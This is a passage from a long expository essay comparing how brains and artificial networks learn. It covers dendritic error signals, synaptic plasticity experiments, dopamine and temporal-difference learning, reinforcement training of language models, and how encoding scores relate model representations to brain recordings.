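One important difference from backpropagation is that the signals tracked the change in the error more closely than the error itself. Suppose the stripes are 60 degrees from the target, turning towards it in one case and away from it in another. The error is the same in both cases, so backpropagation would give a P+ neuron the same upward push, but the dendrites in the mice responded differently. Francioni and colleagues think the results might also fit target propagation.

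The experiment also covers only one step of credit assignment, because the recorded neurons controlled the screen directly. Backpropagation is useful mainly because it computes the error for neurons many layers back, and nobody has shown that the cortex does this. Some other neurons had no direct effect on the screen but were active at the same times as the P+ or P− neurons, and their dendrites showed the same opposite signals. This hints that they were receiving credit for their influence on the controlling neurons, but they might just have had the same inputs.

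The experiment also doesn't show where the signals come from. They might come from higher areas of the cortex, from chemicals such as dopamine, or from local circuits. Because the random assignment had no basis in anatomy, the brain also had to learn which neurons helped, and the recordings don't show how it did so.

Mark Harnett, who led the research, calls it the first biological evidence of learning from neuron-specific signals in the cortex. The restriction to the cortex matters because the cerebellum has a well-known candidate for such a signal, the input that its large Purkinje cells receive from climbing fibres. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* reviews the case that this input carries errors.

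### Synapses that respond to a rise in activity

A teaching signal produces learning only if synapses respond to it correctly. O'Reilly's theory predicts that synapses strengthen when activity rises from the prediction phase to the outcome phase and weaken when it falls.

*Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (Jang, Flores and colleagues, 2026) tested this in slices of mouse hippocampus at the University of California, Davis. O'Reilly, who devised the theory, is a co-author. The researchers stimulated incoming fibres at 25 or 50 pulses per second for 100 milliseconds, then at the same or the other rate for another 100, while injecting a matching low or high current into the receiving neuron. They repeated each pattern ten times and measured the strength of the connection half an hour later.

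The theory's learning rule is

$$\Delta w \propto x^{+}y^{+} - x^{-}y^{-}$$

where $x$ is the activity of the sending neuron, $y$ is that of the receiving neuron, and the plus and minus signs mark the second and first halves. If low activity counts as 1 and high activity as 2, a rise gives 4 − 1 = 3, a fall gives 1 − 4 = −3, and steady activity gives zero. A simple Hebbian rule would add the two products instead of subtracting them, so the order of the halves would make no difference.

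| Stimulation rate | Difference rule | Simple Hebbian rule | Measured strength (1 = no change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, then 50 | 3 | 5 | 1.42 ± 0.15 |
| 50, then 25 | −3 | 5 | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| 25 throughout | 0 | 2 | 1.12 ± 0.15 |
| 50 throughout | 0 | 8 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |

The synapses strengthened when activity rose and weakened when it fell, although the total stimulation was the same. The gap between the two results is 0.69, nearly four times its standard error, so the order clearly mattered. The evidence that steady activity had no effect is weaker. The result for the rising pattern was only 0.30 higher than for steady stimulation at 25 pulses, with a standard error of about 0.21, and each condition had 11 to 18 cells. More cells would be needed to show that a rise strengthens synapses more than steady activity does.

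The experiment always changed both neurons together, so it doesn't show what happens if only the sending neuron speeds up. The rule above predicts strengthening then, but a rule that depends only on the receiving neuron's change predicts none. Jang and colleagues also found that the receiving neurons often fired less than intended, so the high and low currents are a better guide to what happened to those cells than the intended firing rates.

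Jang and colleagues' results show that some synapses can respond to a change in activity over a fifth of a second. They don't show that such changes in a living brain carry errors, or that those errors reach the right neurons. The experimenters produced the rise and fall in activity themselves, and any synapse with a fast strengthening process and a slower weakening process might respond the same way, whatever it evolved for. The tissue also came from the hippocampus rather than the neocortex, the six-layered sheet covering most of the brain's surface. Jang and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the results critical support for the hypothesis that the neocortex learns by backpropagation, as does O'Reilly in treating them as direct evidence for his account of it.

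### Gradients and recordings of the human brain

Researchers can't put calcium indicators into healthy people's brains, so studies of humans rely on less direct measurements. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of backpropagation in existing recordings of people viewing photographs. The functional MRI recordings, which track blood flow to show where activity happens, came from eight people who each saw 10,000 scenes. The magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which detect the magnetic fields of active neurons and show when activity happens, came from four people who saw 22,500 images.

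The team, from Meta AI and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, gave images to DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels. For each image, they recorded the activity in each layer, then calculated the model's loss and ran backpropagation to get each layer's gradients. They tested how well the activity and the gradients separately predicted the brain recordings.

The forward activity matched the brain's visual hierarchy. Early layers best predicted areas near the primary visual cortex, and deeper layers best predicted areas farther from it, with a correlation of 0.35 between an area's distance and its best-matching layer. The timing matched too, since early layers predicted the brain's response sooner than deeper ones.

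If the brain ran something like backpropagation, the gradients should also match brain activity in an orderly way. The gradient for an early layer should appear in an early visual area, where it would be useful, and it should appear late, because errors start at the deepest layer and work backward. The gradients of all eight vision models the team tried did predict brain activity. But gradients from deeper layers tended to best match earlier visual areas (correlation −0.27), which is the reverse of the expected order. The timing was also wrong, because gradients from every layer matched best at the same moment, which was also when the final layer's forward activity matched best.

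A gradient depends on the network's activity as well as its error, as in the two-weight chain, so it contains information about the image. Gradients could therefore predict the brain's response to the image even if the brain computed no gradients. To test for this, Raugel and colleagues checked whether adding gradients improved on predictions from forward activity alone. It did, mostly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared. This improvement could be a sign of learning, or the gradients could be capturing features of the image that are harder to extract from the forward activity.

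Neither spatial correlation is strong. Distance from the primary visual cortex accounts for about 12% of the variation in the best-matching layer for forward activity and about 7% for gradients. So the evidence that gradients lack the expected order is stronger than the evidence that they follow the reverse order.

### What passive viewing and brain scans can't settle

The gradients were computed from DINOv3's errors, not from errors made by the people in the scanner. DINOv3 learns by training one network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, and nobody knows whether the visual cortex has a similar objective. A brain could run exact backpropagation on a different loss and produce quite different gradients. The people were also looking at still photographs and not learning a new visual skill, so their visual areas may have had few errors to send.

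Functional MRI scans also blur together the signals that matter most, because each point in a scan averages over a very large number of neurons. In Francioni's mice, the P+ and P− neurons were mixed in the same small patch of cortex. If half the cells in such a patch received a signal of 0.1 and the other half −0.1, the average would be zero, and a scanner could miss a teaching signal that was reaching every cell. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that scans can't separate the cortex's layers well enough to isolate activity in apical dendrites either.

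This criticism has a limit, though, because the same MEG recordings did reveal the order of the forward activity. If errors travelled back through the visual areas as a second wave of firing, about as strong and as slow as the first, the recordings should have revealed its order too. So the study is reasonable evidence against a large backward wave during ordinary viewing, at least for errors like DINOv3's. It is much weaker evidence against errors that stay inside dendrites. Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and deep networks probably learn by fundamentally different mechanisms, which is a stronger claim than these recordings support.

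### Learning from a single event

Some plasticity fits neither Hebbian learning nor backpropagation. The best-studied example comes from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. About a decade ago, Jeffrey Magee and his students were recording from mice on a treadmill when they noticed that a silent cell could become a place cell after a single plateau potential, an unusual event in which the cell's dendrites stay strongly active for a tenth of a second or more. The next time the mouse reached the spot where this had happened, the cell fired.

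Magee's group named this behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity. *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity*, by Madar, Milstein and colleagues, compares it with the standard form of Hebbian plasticity, in which a synapse changes only if the two neurons fire within milliseconds of each other, and usually only after many repetitions. A plateau can change synapses that were active up to about five seconds before or after it. In computer models fitted to the data, the largest change is also 8 to 16 times as big as in the standard form.

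If the window lasts four seconds, a mouse running at 10 centimetres per second covers 40 centimetres in that time, and one running at 30 covers 120, so the faster mouse should end up with a cell that responds over a longer stretch of track. With a window of 20 milliseconds, the distances would be 0.2 and 0.6 centimetres, and running speed would hardly matter. Magee's group confirmed that cells responded over a longer stretch if the mouse had been running faster when the plateau occurred.

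The usual explanation is that each active synapse keeps a temporary chemical trace, and a plateau then changes the synapses that still have one. This would help with credit assignment because a plateau resembles a teaching signal for a particular neuron, affecting only its recently active inputs. But a gradient's sign and size depend on the error, whereas a plateau's effect depends on when each input was active and how strong the synapse already was. For example, a plateau in a new location can strengthen the inputs for that place and weaken those for the old one.

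This plasticity also creates responses to things other than places. *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* describes mice learning a memory task with odours. New responses to an odour appeared after large, plateau-like events, and also after the researchers used light to trigger similar events in single neurons.

Its importance outside the hippocampus is less clear. Experiments on slices of prefrontal cortex found a slow form of plasticity, but with quite different timing. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026), the neuroscientist Daniel Dombeck cautions that even in the hippocampus his lab has found it in only some cells. Anant Jain, who studies its chemistry, doubts it should count as non-Hebbian, because Hebb never said the two neurons had to fire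 within milliseconds of each other.

O'Reilly adds a seconds-long mechanism, behavioural timescale plasticity, to his main rule. Some cells would have to use both mechanisms, since Jang's slices came from the same part of the hippocampus where Magee's group found plateau-driven plasticity. The two seem to be different processes, because Jang's ten repetitions took only about six seconds in total, and a rule with a window of several seconds could hardly depend on which half of a 200-millisecond burst came first.

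### Two rules in one neuron

An artificial network normally applies one learning rule to all its weights. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, found that a single neuron can use at least two. They followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of living mice as they learned to press a lever. One fluorescent sensor showed when a synapse received the neurotransmitter glutamate, and another showed when the neuron was active (Dolan, 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*). Over two weeks of practice, the mice became faster and more consistent.

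On the basal dendrites, near the cell body, synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, as Hebb's rule predicts. On the apical dendrites, they tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as their neighbours, whether or not the neuron fired. When the researchers suppressed firing in some neurons, strengthening declined on the basal dendrites but not on the apical ones. This is much stronger evidence than the correlations alone that the two kinds of dendrite follow different rules.

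In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, Takaki Komiyama says the discovery "fundamentally changes" how researchers understand the way the brain solves credit assignment. The discovery certainly complicates the problem, but neither rule contains an obvious error signal. An error could still act indirectly, for example by affecting whether the neuron fires or which neighbouring inputs are active together. Some dendritic models of backpropagation also require inputs that carry errors to learn differently from those that carry sensory information. Two rules in one neuron are compatible with those models, although the models didn't predict these particular rules. The experiment covered only one type of neuron in one area of the mouse brain.

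### Which rules the results exclude

This result most clearly rules out the idea that the cortex learns only from one signal broadcast to every neuron, because such a signal can't explain why P+ and P− dendrites responded in opposite ways. Broadcast signals such as dopamine may still matter, but at least some cortical neurons also receive signals that depend on their own role.

A purely Hebbian account, based only on coincident activity, can't explain why the order of high and low activity mattered in Jang's slices, or how a plateau changes synapses that were active seconds earlier. It also can't explain why synapses on the apical dendrites in Wright's study strengthened even when the neuron couldn't fire. Hebbian learning clearly exists, since the basal dendrites of the same neurons seem to use it. But no single rule that applies to every synapse in the same way, Hebbian or otherwise, can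 explain all of these results.

Textbook backpropagation, in which a separate wave of errors follows the forward pass, also looks unlikely, though the evidence against it is weaker. Raugel and colleagues found no such wave in people, and the dendritic signals in mice tracked changes in the error instead of the error itself.

Several approximations of backpropagation remain plausible, but none fits all of these results. Models that keep errors in dendrites correctly predicted that dendrites would carry neuron-specific signals, but most predicted that those signals would represent the error. O'Reilly's theory correctly predicted the effect of rising and falling activity, but it doesn't require separate signals in the dendrites. Both his theory and the finding in Francioni's mice involve change over time, but in the theory a change in the neuron's activity *is* the error, whereas in the mice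 the dendritic activity reflected a change in the error on the screen.

An experiment could separate the remaining candidates by adding one more layer. Researchers would let one group of neurons control the screen, identify a second group that drives the first, and record from the second group's dendrites. If the cortex approximates backpropagation, the signal in each neuron in the second group should depend on whether its connections lead mainly to P+ or to P− cells, and it should reverse if the researchers swap the roles of the P+ and P− cells.

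## Test reward learning against dopamine recordings

The best-established match between a learning algorithm and the brain concerns dopamine, a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release in the striatum and several other areas. Temporal-difference learning predicts when these neurons fire more, when they fire less, and roughly by how much. Experiments on animal conditioning inspired the method, according to Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018), so its fit with animal behavior is unsurprising. But Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it in the early 1980s, about ten years before anyone compared it with dopamine recordings, so it was not designed to fit dopamine neurons.

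### The error moves from the juice to the cue

An animal could check a prediction by waiting for all the rewards that follow, but it would have to remember what it had predicted and why. Temporal-difference learning avoids this by comparing each prediction with the next one. The error is the reward, plus the discounted next prediction, minus the current prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

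Here $V_t$ is the current prediction of future reward, $r_t$ is any reward that arrives before the next prediction, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds a fraction of the error to the current prediction.

Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits through a short delay and gets juice worth 1. Let the discount be 0.9 and the fraction 0.5, and let all predictions start at zero. The light comes on at random times, so the prediction just before it stays at zero. On the first trial the only error is at the juice. It equals 1 and raises the prediction for the delay to 0.5. On the second trial the juice is partly expected, so its error is 0.5. An error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 now also occurs when the delay begins, and it raises the prediction for the light to 0.225. On the third trial the light produces an error of 0.9 × 0.225, or about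 0.20.

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the start of the delay | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Fully trained | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully trained, no juice | 0.81 | 0 | −1.00 |

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this pattern with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. The monkeys were learning to touch a lever when a light came on to get juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the firing dropped below its normal rate exactly when the juice would have arrived, even though this was more than a second after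 the light and nothing in between marked the time.

The drop is the most telling result, because a neuron that simply responded to pleasant or surprising sights and tastes would not be expected to change its firing when nothing happened. The theory also explains an older finding called blocking, in which a rat that already knows a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound later added to the light, because no error remains to drive learning. The recordings match the theory numerically as well. The review *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that, in a task with several steps, monkeys' dopamine responses closely followed the calculated error from step to step.

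The example makes the large assumption that the learner can tell "light" and "delay" apart and keep a separate prediction for each. Schultz and colleagues gave their model a separate signal for every time step after the light, and acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of such intervals. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, object that a brain could hardly have a ready-made set of timers for every possible stimulus. Much of the later dispute is about what a model may assume about how the brain represents the time after a stimulus.

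### Different neurons, different expectations

In 1997 the dopamine neurons all seemed to respond in nearly the same way. Since then, AI researchers have built reinforcement learning programs that predict the whole distribution of possible rewards, not just the average. This change led to large gains on many tasks, according to *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2025).

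One way to do this is to use many predictors that differ in how much they learn from positive errors (more reward than predicted) and negative errors (less reward than predicted). Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance. A predictor that learns equally from both kinds of error settles at 0.5. One that learns three times as fast from positive errors settles at 0.75, where the upward and downward updates balance on average. One that learns three times as fast from negative errors settles at 0.25. If a reward of 0.5 then arrives, it produces a negative error in the 0.75 predictor and a positive error in the 0.25 predictor.

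Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard looked for this pattern in mouse dopamine neurons in 2020. The mice received rewards of seven sizes at random. Some neurons fired more for a middling reward while others fired less, and the neurons with higher reference points also responded more strongly to positive errors than to negative ones. The team could reconstruct the approximate range of rewards from the neurons' responses. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar diversity among single neurons in the monkey cortex, including consistent differences in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises. This evidence is impressive because the algorithm came from engineering and led researchers to a pattern they had overlooked or averaged away.

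Two papers published together in Nature in 2025 examined how dopamine neurons represent the timing of rewards as well as their size. Paul Masset and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in mice discount delayed rewards at different rates. Suppose one reward of 1 arrives after one second and another of 4 arrives after three seconds. At a discount factor of 0.5 per second, both are worth 0.5, so a neuron with that factor can't distinguish them. At a factor of 0.9, they are worth 0.9 and about 2.9. Together, neurons with these two factors carry information about both size and delay. In the companion paper, Margarida Sousa and colleagues showed that the activity of a group of dopamine neurons contains something like a map of how much reward is coming and when. Neuroscience News compares the older models, which predict only an average, to judging a meal without knowing the wait or the portion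 size.

### A theory that works backward from the reward

The most serious challenge comes from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Jeong, Taylor and colleagues proposed that animals learn by looking back from a reward to see what came before it. Dopamine would then mark events whose causes are worth learning. They named their model ANCCR, for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations".

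Looking forward and looking backward can give very different answers. If a tone comes before every reward but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, the forward association is 10% and the backward association is 100%. An animal that stores the backward figure can still make predictions by using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = P(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

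In most experiments the two associations rise and fall together, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the theories should disagree. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where earlier support for the temporal-difference theory was strongest. Five of the tests give a good idea of the case:

| What happened to the mice | Temporal-difference prediction | ANCCR prediction | Dopamine or behaviour observed |
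|---|---|---|---|
| They tasted sucrose for the first time, at random intervals | Response to sucrose falls slightly with experience | It rises | It rose in every mouse |
| The wait since the last sucrose was longer than usual | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger response |
| The delay between cue and sucrose went from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue shrinks | Little change | No significant change |
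| The sucrose stopped coming after the cue | Response to the cue fades to zero as the mice stop licking | It outlasts the licking | It outlasted the licking |
| The team suppressed dopamine neurons between the second of two cues and the reward | No learning | Slower learning | Every mouse learned |

The first result is hard to reconcile with a prediction error. The error is largest when a reward is completely unexpected, so the response should have been highest at the start. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they probably weren't only gradually discovering that they liked sucrose. Jeong and colleagues also did not find the intermediate step in the worked example, where the error moves through the delay toward the cue, although another laboratory had reported seeing it.

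Jeong and colleagues concluded that dopamine release in this area does not carry a temporal-difference error. But they acknowledged that they had tested only the usual assumptions about how an animal divides up a task. They wrote that the temporal-difference theory is currently unfalsifiable if researchers have enough freedom to choose those divisions.

### The reply from Harvard

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) used that freedom, but applied it to a new experiment. Mice learned that odour A led to water 75% of the time. One group then also received water with no warning. A second group received the same amount of extra water, but a new odour, C, came before it. In both groups, odour A now came before half of all rewards, so a simple backward count would give the same result for both.

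In mice given unannounced water, the dopamine response to odour A fell sharply and anticipatory licking decreased. When odour C announced the water, the dopamine response fell much less and licking hardly changed. The temporal-difference account treats the response to odour A as a jump from the prediction just before it. If water can arrive at any moment, that earlier prediction is already fairly high, so the jump is smaller. If odour C always comes a few seconds before the water, the earlier prediction stays lower because water can't arrive immediately. ANCCR could not reproduce the results.

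This explanation requires the model to represent how likely the next trial is to begin, and Qian and colleagues first built that in by hand. They then trained a recurrent network with no more than 50 hidden units on the same odours and rewards that the mice received, and it learned a similar representation of timing. This answers part of the complaint about flexibility, because nobody chose the network's internal states to fit the data.

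Both laboratories use licking as a sign of what a mouse predicts, but this may be too simple. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* argues that bursts of dopamine also help produce the behaviour itself.

### New evidence on both sides

The Harvard group next looked for the circuit that does the subtraction. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) replaced natural rewards with light that activated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens. After an odour had repeatedly preceded the light, dopamine neurons began to respond to the odour, and their activity dipped when the light failed to come. These changes were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. But a group of striatal neurons, called D1 neurons after their type of dopamine receptor, had also begun to respond to the odour in a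 way that looked like a prediction of reward.

The team then activated D1 neurons directly in untrained mice. Steady activation produced a burst of dopamine at the start and a dip at the end, and a slow upward ramp followed by a sudden stop produced a large dip. The circuit seems to add the D1 neurons' current activity and subtract their activity from a moment earlier, which is roughly what $\gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$ requires. From the relative strength of the two effects, Campbell and colleagues calculated a discount factor of 0.53 per second, which makes a reward three seconds away worth about 15% of an immediate one. They note that Masset's group found a similar average, 0.56, but Sousa's found about 0.9, which would make the same reward worth 73% of an immediate one.

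A matching circuit is stronger evidence than matching activity, since many algorithms could produce similar activity. Still, Namboodiri told Mesa (2026, *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*) that the finding doesn't rule out ANCCR, which also involves a difference between current and previous values. Kauê Costa, a psychologist who was not involved, said the case would be stronger if activating the circuit changed the animals' choices.

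Namboodiri's group has found two results that standard temporal-difference models did not predict. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a tone predicted sucrose, leaving either one minute or ten minutes between trials. Mice with one-minute gaps needed 94 trials on average to learn this, while mice with ten-minute gaps needed fewer than 9. Both groups needed about an hour and a half of training, so having a tenth as many trials in that time apparently did not slow learning.

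The temporal-difference formula is compatible with this result because it specifies the size of the error but not the size of the learning step. A rule making the step proportional to the time between rewards could be added. ANCCR implies such a rule, but standard models don't include one. The result also matters for comparing how efficiently brains and machines learn, since the same mouse brain can look ten times as efficient per example when the examples are further apart. A pause between examples makes no difference to an ordinary artificial network.

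The second result concerns forgetting. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, taught mice that two tones, A and B, each led to sucrose half the time. They then played tone A without sucrose until the mice stopped responding. When the sucrose came back, these mice relearned tone A within a few trials, so the memory had survived. Other mice got the same unrewarded sessions, followed by days when tone B sometimes led to sucrose and tone A never played. They relearned tone A much more slowly. ANCCR predicts this, because each reward not preceded by tone A weakens the backward association. In a related experiment, suppressing dopamine neurons when the sucrose arrived protected the memory.

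Temporal-difference models can explain why the memory survived in the first group if we assume the mice inferred a new, unrewarded context. But it is much harder for them to explain why later rewards after a different tone would erase it. The recurrent-network approach that Qian and colleagues used also failed on a simpler version of the experiment.

Neither theory explains all the evidence. The basic pattern of bursts and dips is well established, since both theories have to reproduce it. Campbell's circuit makes it likely that at least part of the dopamine system computes something close to a temporal difference. There is much weaker evidence that animals learn about rewards using the textbook algorithm, which has a fixed learning rate and a purely forward-looking memory.

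### Dopamine errors that are not about reward

Some dopamine neurons appear to drive learning without signalling value. In another 2025 Nature paper, Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mice made a movement, whether or not a reward followed, and rose less as the movement became more predictable from the sound. They called this an action prediction error. For example, the error is 0.4 if a mouse goes left when its past behaviour made that 60% likely, and 0.05 if it was 95% likely. Learning from such errors makes an animal more likely to repeat what it usually does, which could be how habits form.

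The same quantity appears in the pretraining of language models, where the error for the token that came next is one minus the probability the model assigned to it. Only the form of the error is similar, since the mouse learns from its own actions and the model learns from other people's text.

In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented the cue after the reward instead of before it. Animals still learned about the cue, but not if the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons during the change from reward to cue. The researchers conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal. Such a signal could help animals learn which events follow which, and so build the kind of world model that planning needs.

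These findings give dopamine a larger role in learning but weaken its original match with reward-learning algorithms. A theory in which every dopamine neuron signals one number was easy to test. If different groups of neurons can signal errors about averages, ranges, delays, actions or sequences, researchers need to specify in advance which error a given group should carry.

### What the formula leaves out

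In the 1997 model, each weight connects one input directly to the prediction. It changes in proportion to the error times the activity of that input:

$$\Delta w_i \propto \delta\, x_i$$

This has the same form as the update for the second weight in the two-weight chain, the one next to the output. The formula doesn't show how to change a connection several layers further back. Qian and colleagues trained their recurrent network by starting from the temporal-difference error and using backpropagation to assign credit. Even if a brain computed the error perfectly, it would still need some method for assigning credit.

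Schultz and colleagues saw part of this problem when they warned that a single broadcast number might be enough only when an animal has few choices, and that an animal relying on it might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Etter thinks global signals like dopamine are probably not the main drivers of credit assignment, but that they could work with local feedback by controlling when synapses change and in which direction. That would fit the neuron-specific signals in the cortex of Francioni's mice. The diversity among dopamine neurons helps a little, but even thousands of different signals are far fewer than the synapses they would have to guide.

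The formula also takes the reward as given. It is still unclear how the brain decides what a reward is worth, as the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw told Mesa. The answer probably involves the inborn objectives that Byrnes and Marblestone describe. A reward's value can't be fixed, because water is worth more to a thirsty animal. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the brain learns separate predictions for food, water and other needs, then weights them by the body's current state. If one path has predictions of 0.8 for food and 0.1 for water, and another has 0.2 and 0.7, a hungry animal can take the first and a thirsty one the second without learning anything new.

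### Reinforcement training of language models

As in the dopamine theory, the reinforcement stage of a language model's training compares an outcome with an expectation and adjusts behaviour by the difference, but it can use a different algorithm. In DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization, the expectation is the average score of a group of attempts at the same prompt, and every token in an attempt gets the same credit. The method keeps no running prediction of reward, so it computes no temporal difference.

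In the earlier case, two attempts out of eight succeed and each success is worth +0.75. One of the successful attempts could begin with a false start, then find the key step and finish correctly. A temporal-difference learner might estimate the chance of success at 0.25 at first, 0.10 after the false start and 0.90 after the key step. With no discounting, its errors would be −0.15, +0.80 and +0.10. These also add up to 0.75, but they discourage the false start and give most of the credit to the key step. The group method rewards all three parts equally. It can still learn to avoid false starts, because they appear more often in failed attempts, but it needs many attempts.

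Proximal policy optimization, which OpenAI used for some of its early chat models, is closer to the dopamine theory. It usually trains a second network to predict the eventual reward and calculates temporal-difference errors from those predictions. But like the group method, it relies on backpropagation, so switching to it would make the teaching signal more like dopamine without making the rest of the model's learning more like the brain's.

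## Compare the internal representations of models and brains

Most comparisons between brains and artificial networks examine the representations that learning produces, not the learning process. Researchers show a person and a trained model the same pictures or sentences, then measure how similarly the two encode them. These studies have produced the best-known evidence that current AI resembles the brain. That evidence is easy to misread, because a model with thousands of units can predict brain activity for reasons that have little to do with seeing or understanding.

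### How to compute an encoding score

Suppose a person reads several hundred sentences in an fMRI scanner, which measures the response of every voxel, a small block of brain tissue. The researcher runs the same sentences through a language model and records the activity of one layer. For each voxel, the researcher then looks for a weighted sum of the model's units that predicts the response. The usual method is ridge regression:

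$$\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

Here $X$ has a row for each sentence and a column for each unit, $y$ lists the voxel's responses, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the weights small. Without the penalty, a regression with more units than sentences could fit every response perfectly, including the noise, and still predict new responses badly. Units often outnumber sentences. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 1,600 units per layer, while one widely used experiment has only 384 sentences.

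In a model with a single unit, the unit's activity for four sentences might be 1, 2, −1 and −2, and the voxel's responses might be 1, 1, −1 and −1. Then $X^{\top}X$ is 10 and $X^{\top}y$ is 6, so a penalty of 2 gives a weight of 6/12, or 0.5. If the unit's activity for four new sentences is 2, 1, −1 and −2, the predictions are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. The raw score is the correlation between these predictions and the voxel's actual responses. If those responses are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the score is 0.32.

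A model may get a low raw score because brain recordings are noisy. Researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the score that a perfect model would get, from how consistently a brain responds to the same input or how well people's responses predict each other's. They then divide the raw score by the ceiling. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) gives a ceiling of 0.82 for some recordings from monkeys' visual cortex and 0.32 for its best recordings of people reading. A raw score of 0.32 becomes 0.39 with the first ceiling and about 1 with the second. A model can therefore reach 100% of the ceiling while accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in the recording.

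Correlation also ignores the size of the predictions. In the example, the model's correlation is positive, but its squared errors add up to 4.5, while predicting zero every time would give only 4. A stricter measure is the share of the squared error that the model removes, which here is 1 − 4.5/4, or −0.125.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis compares a model with a brain without fitting any weights. The researcher measures how different the model's activity is for each pair of inputs, does the same for the brain, and correlates the two lists of differences. Suppose the model's differences are 1 for cat and dog, 4 for cat and car, and 5 for dog and car, and the brain's are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. Cat and dog are the most similar pair in both, but the other two pairs are in the opposite order, so the rank correlation is 0.5.

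This method suits small sets of inputs and questions about how a whole brain area groups things. But it usually counts all units equally, so a few units that match the brain can be hard to detect among thousands that don't. Regression can pick out those few, so it is better for predicting particular neurons or voxels and for testing rival explanations. The same ability also makes a high score easier to get.

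Neither method reveals the weights that produce the activity. The two chains described at the start, whose middle units had values of 0.5 and 2 for the same input, would match perfectly under both methods.

### The results that made the case

The first major success was in vision. Yamins, Hong and colleagues showed two macaque monkeys 5,760 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds (*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, 2014). They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, and 128 sites in V4, the area that provides most of IT's input. They tested thousands of small artificial networks on the same images. Networks that were better at sorting the objects into categories also tended to predict IT activity better, with a correlation of 0.78 among networks selected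 only for how well they sorted.

The team then built a larger network that matched human performance. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and the layer below predicted 51.7% in V4. The correct category labels alone predicted IT less well, so the match involved more than categories. The match also held when the team fitted the regression on half the categories and tested it on the other half.

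This network got its features from a search rather than from backpropagation. The team tried different designs and different ranges for the random weights, and kept whatever sorted objects best. The result was good evidence that the demands of recognising objects shape visual cortex, but it was not evidence that the cortex learns by backpropagation.

Schrimpf and colleagues extended the approach to language, comparing 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL came close to 100% of the ceiling on two of them: fMRI scans of people reading short passages, and recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain while people read single sentences. On the third, fMRI scans of people listening to stories, it reached 32% of a ceiling of 0.20, a raw correlation of about 0.06. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better (correlation 0.44), while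 performance on other language tests, such as judging grammar, was unrelated to the match. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language. But a correlation of 0.44 leaves about four fifths of the variation between models unexplained, and the models also differed in size and design.

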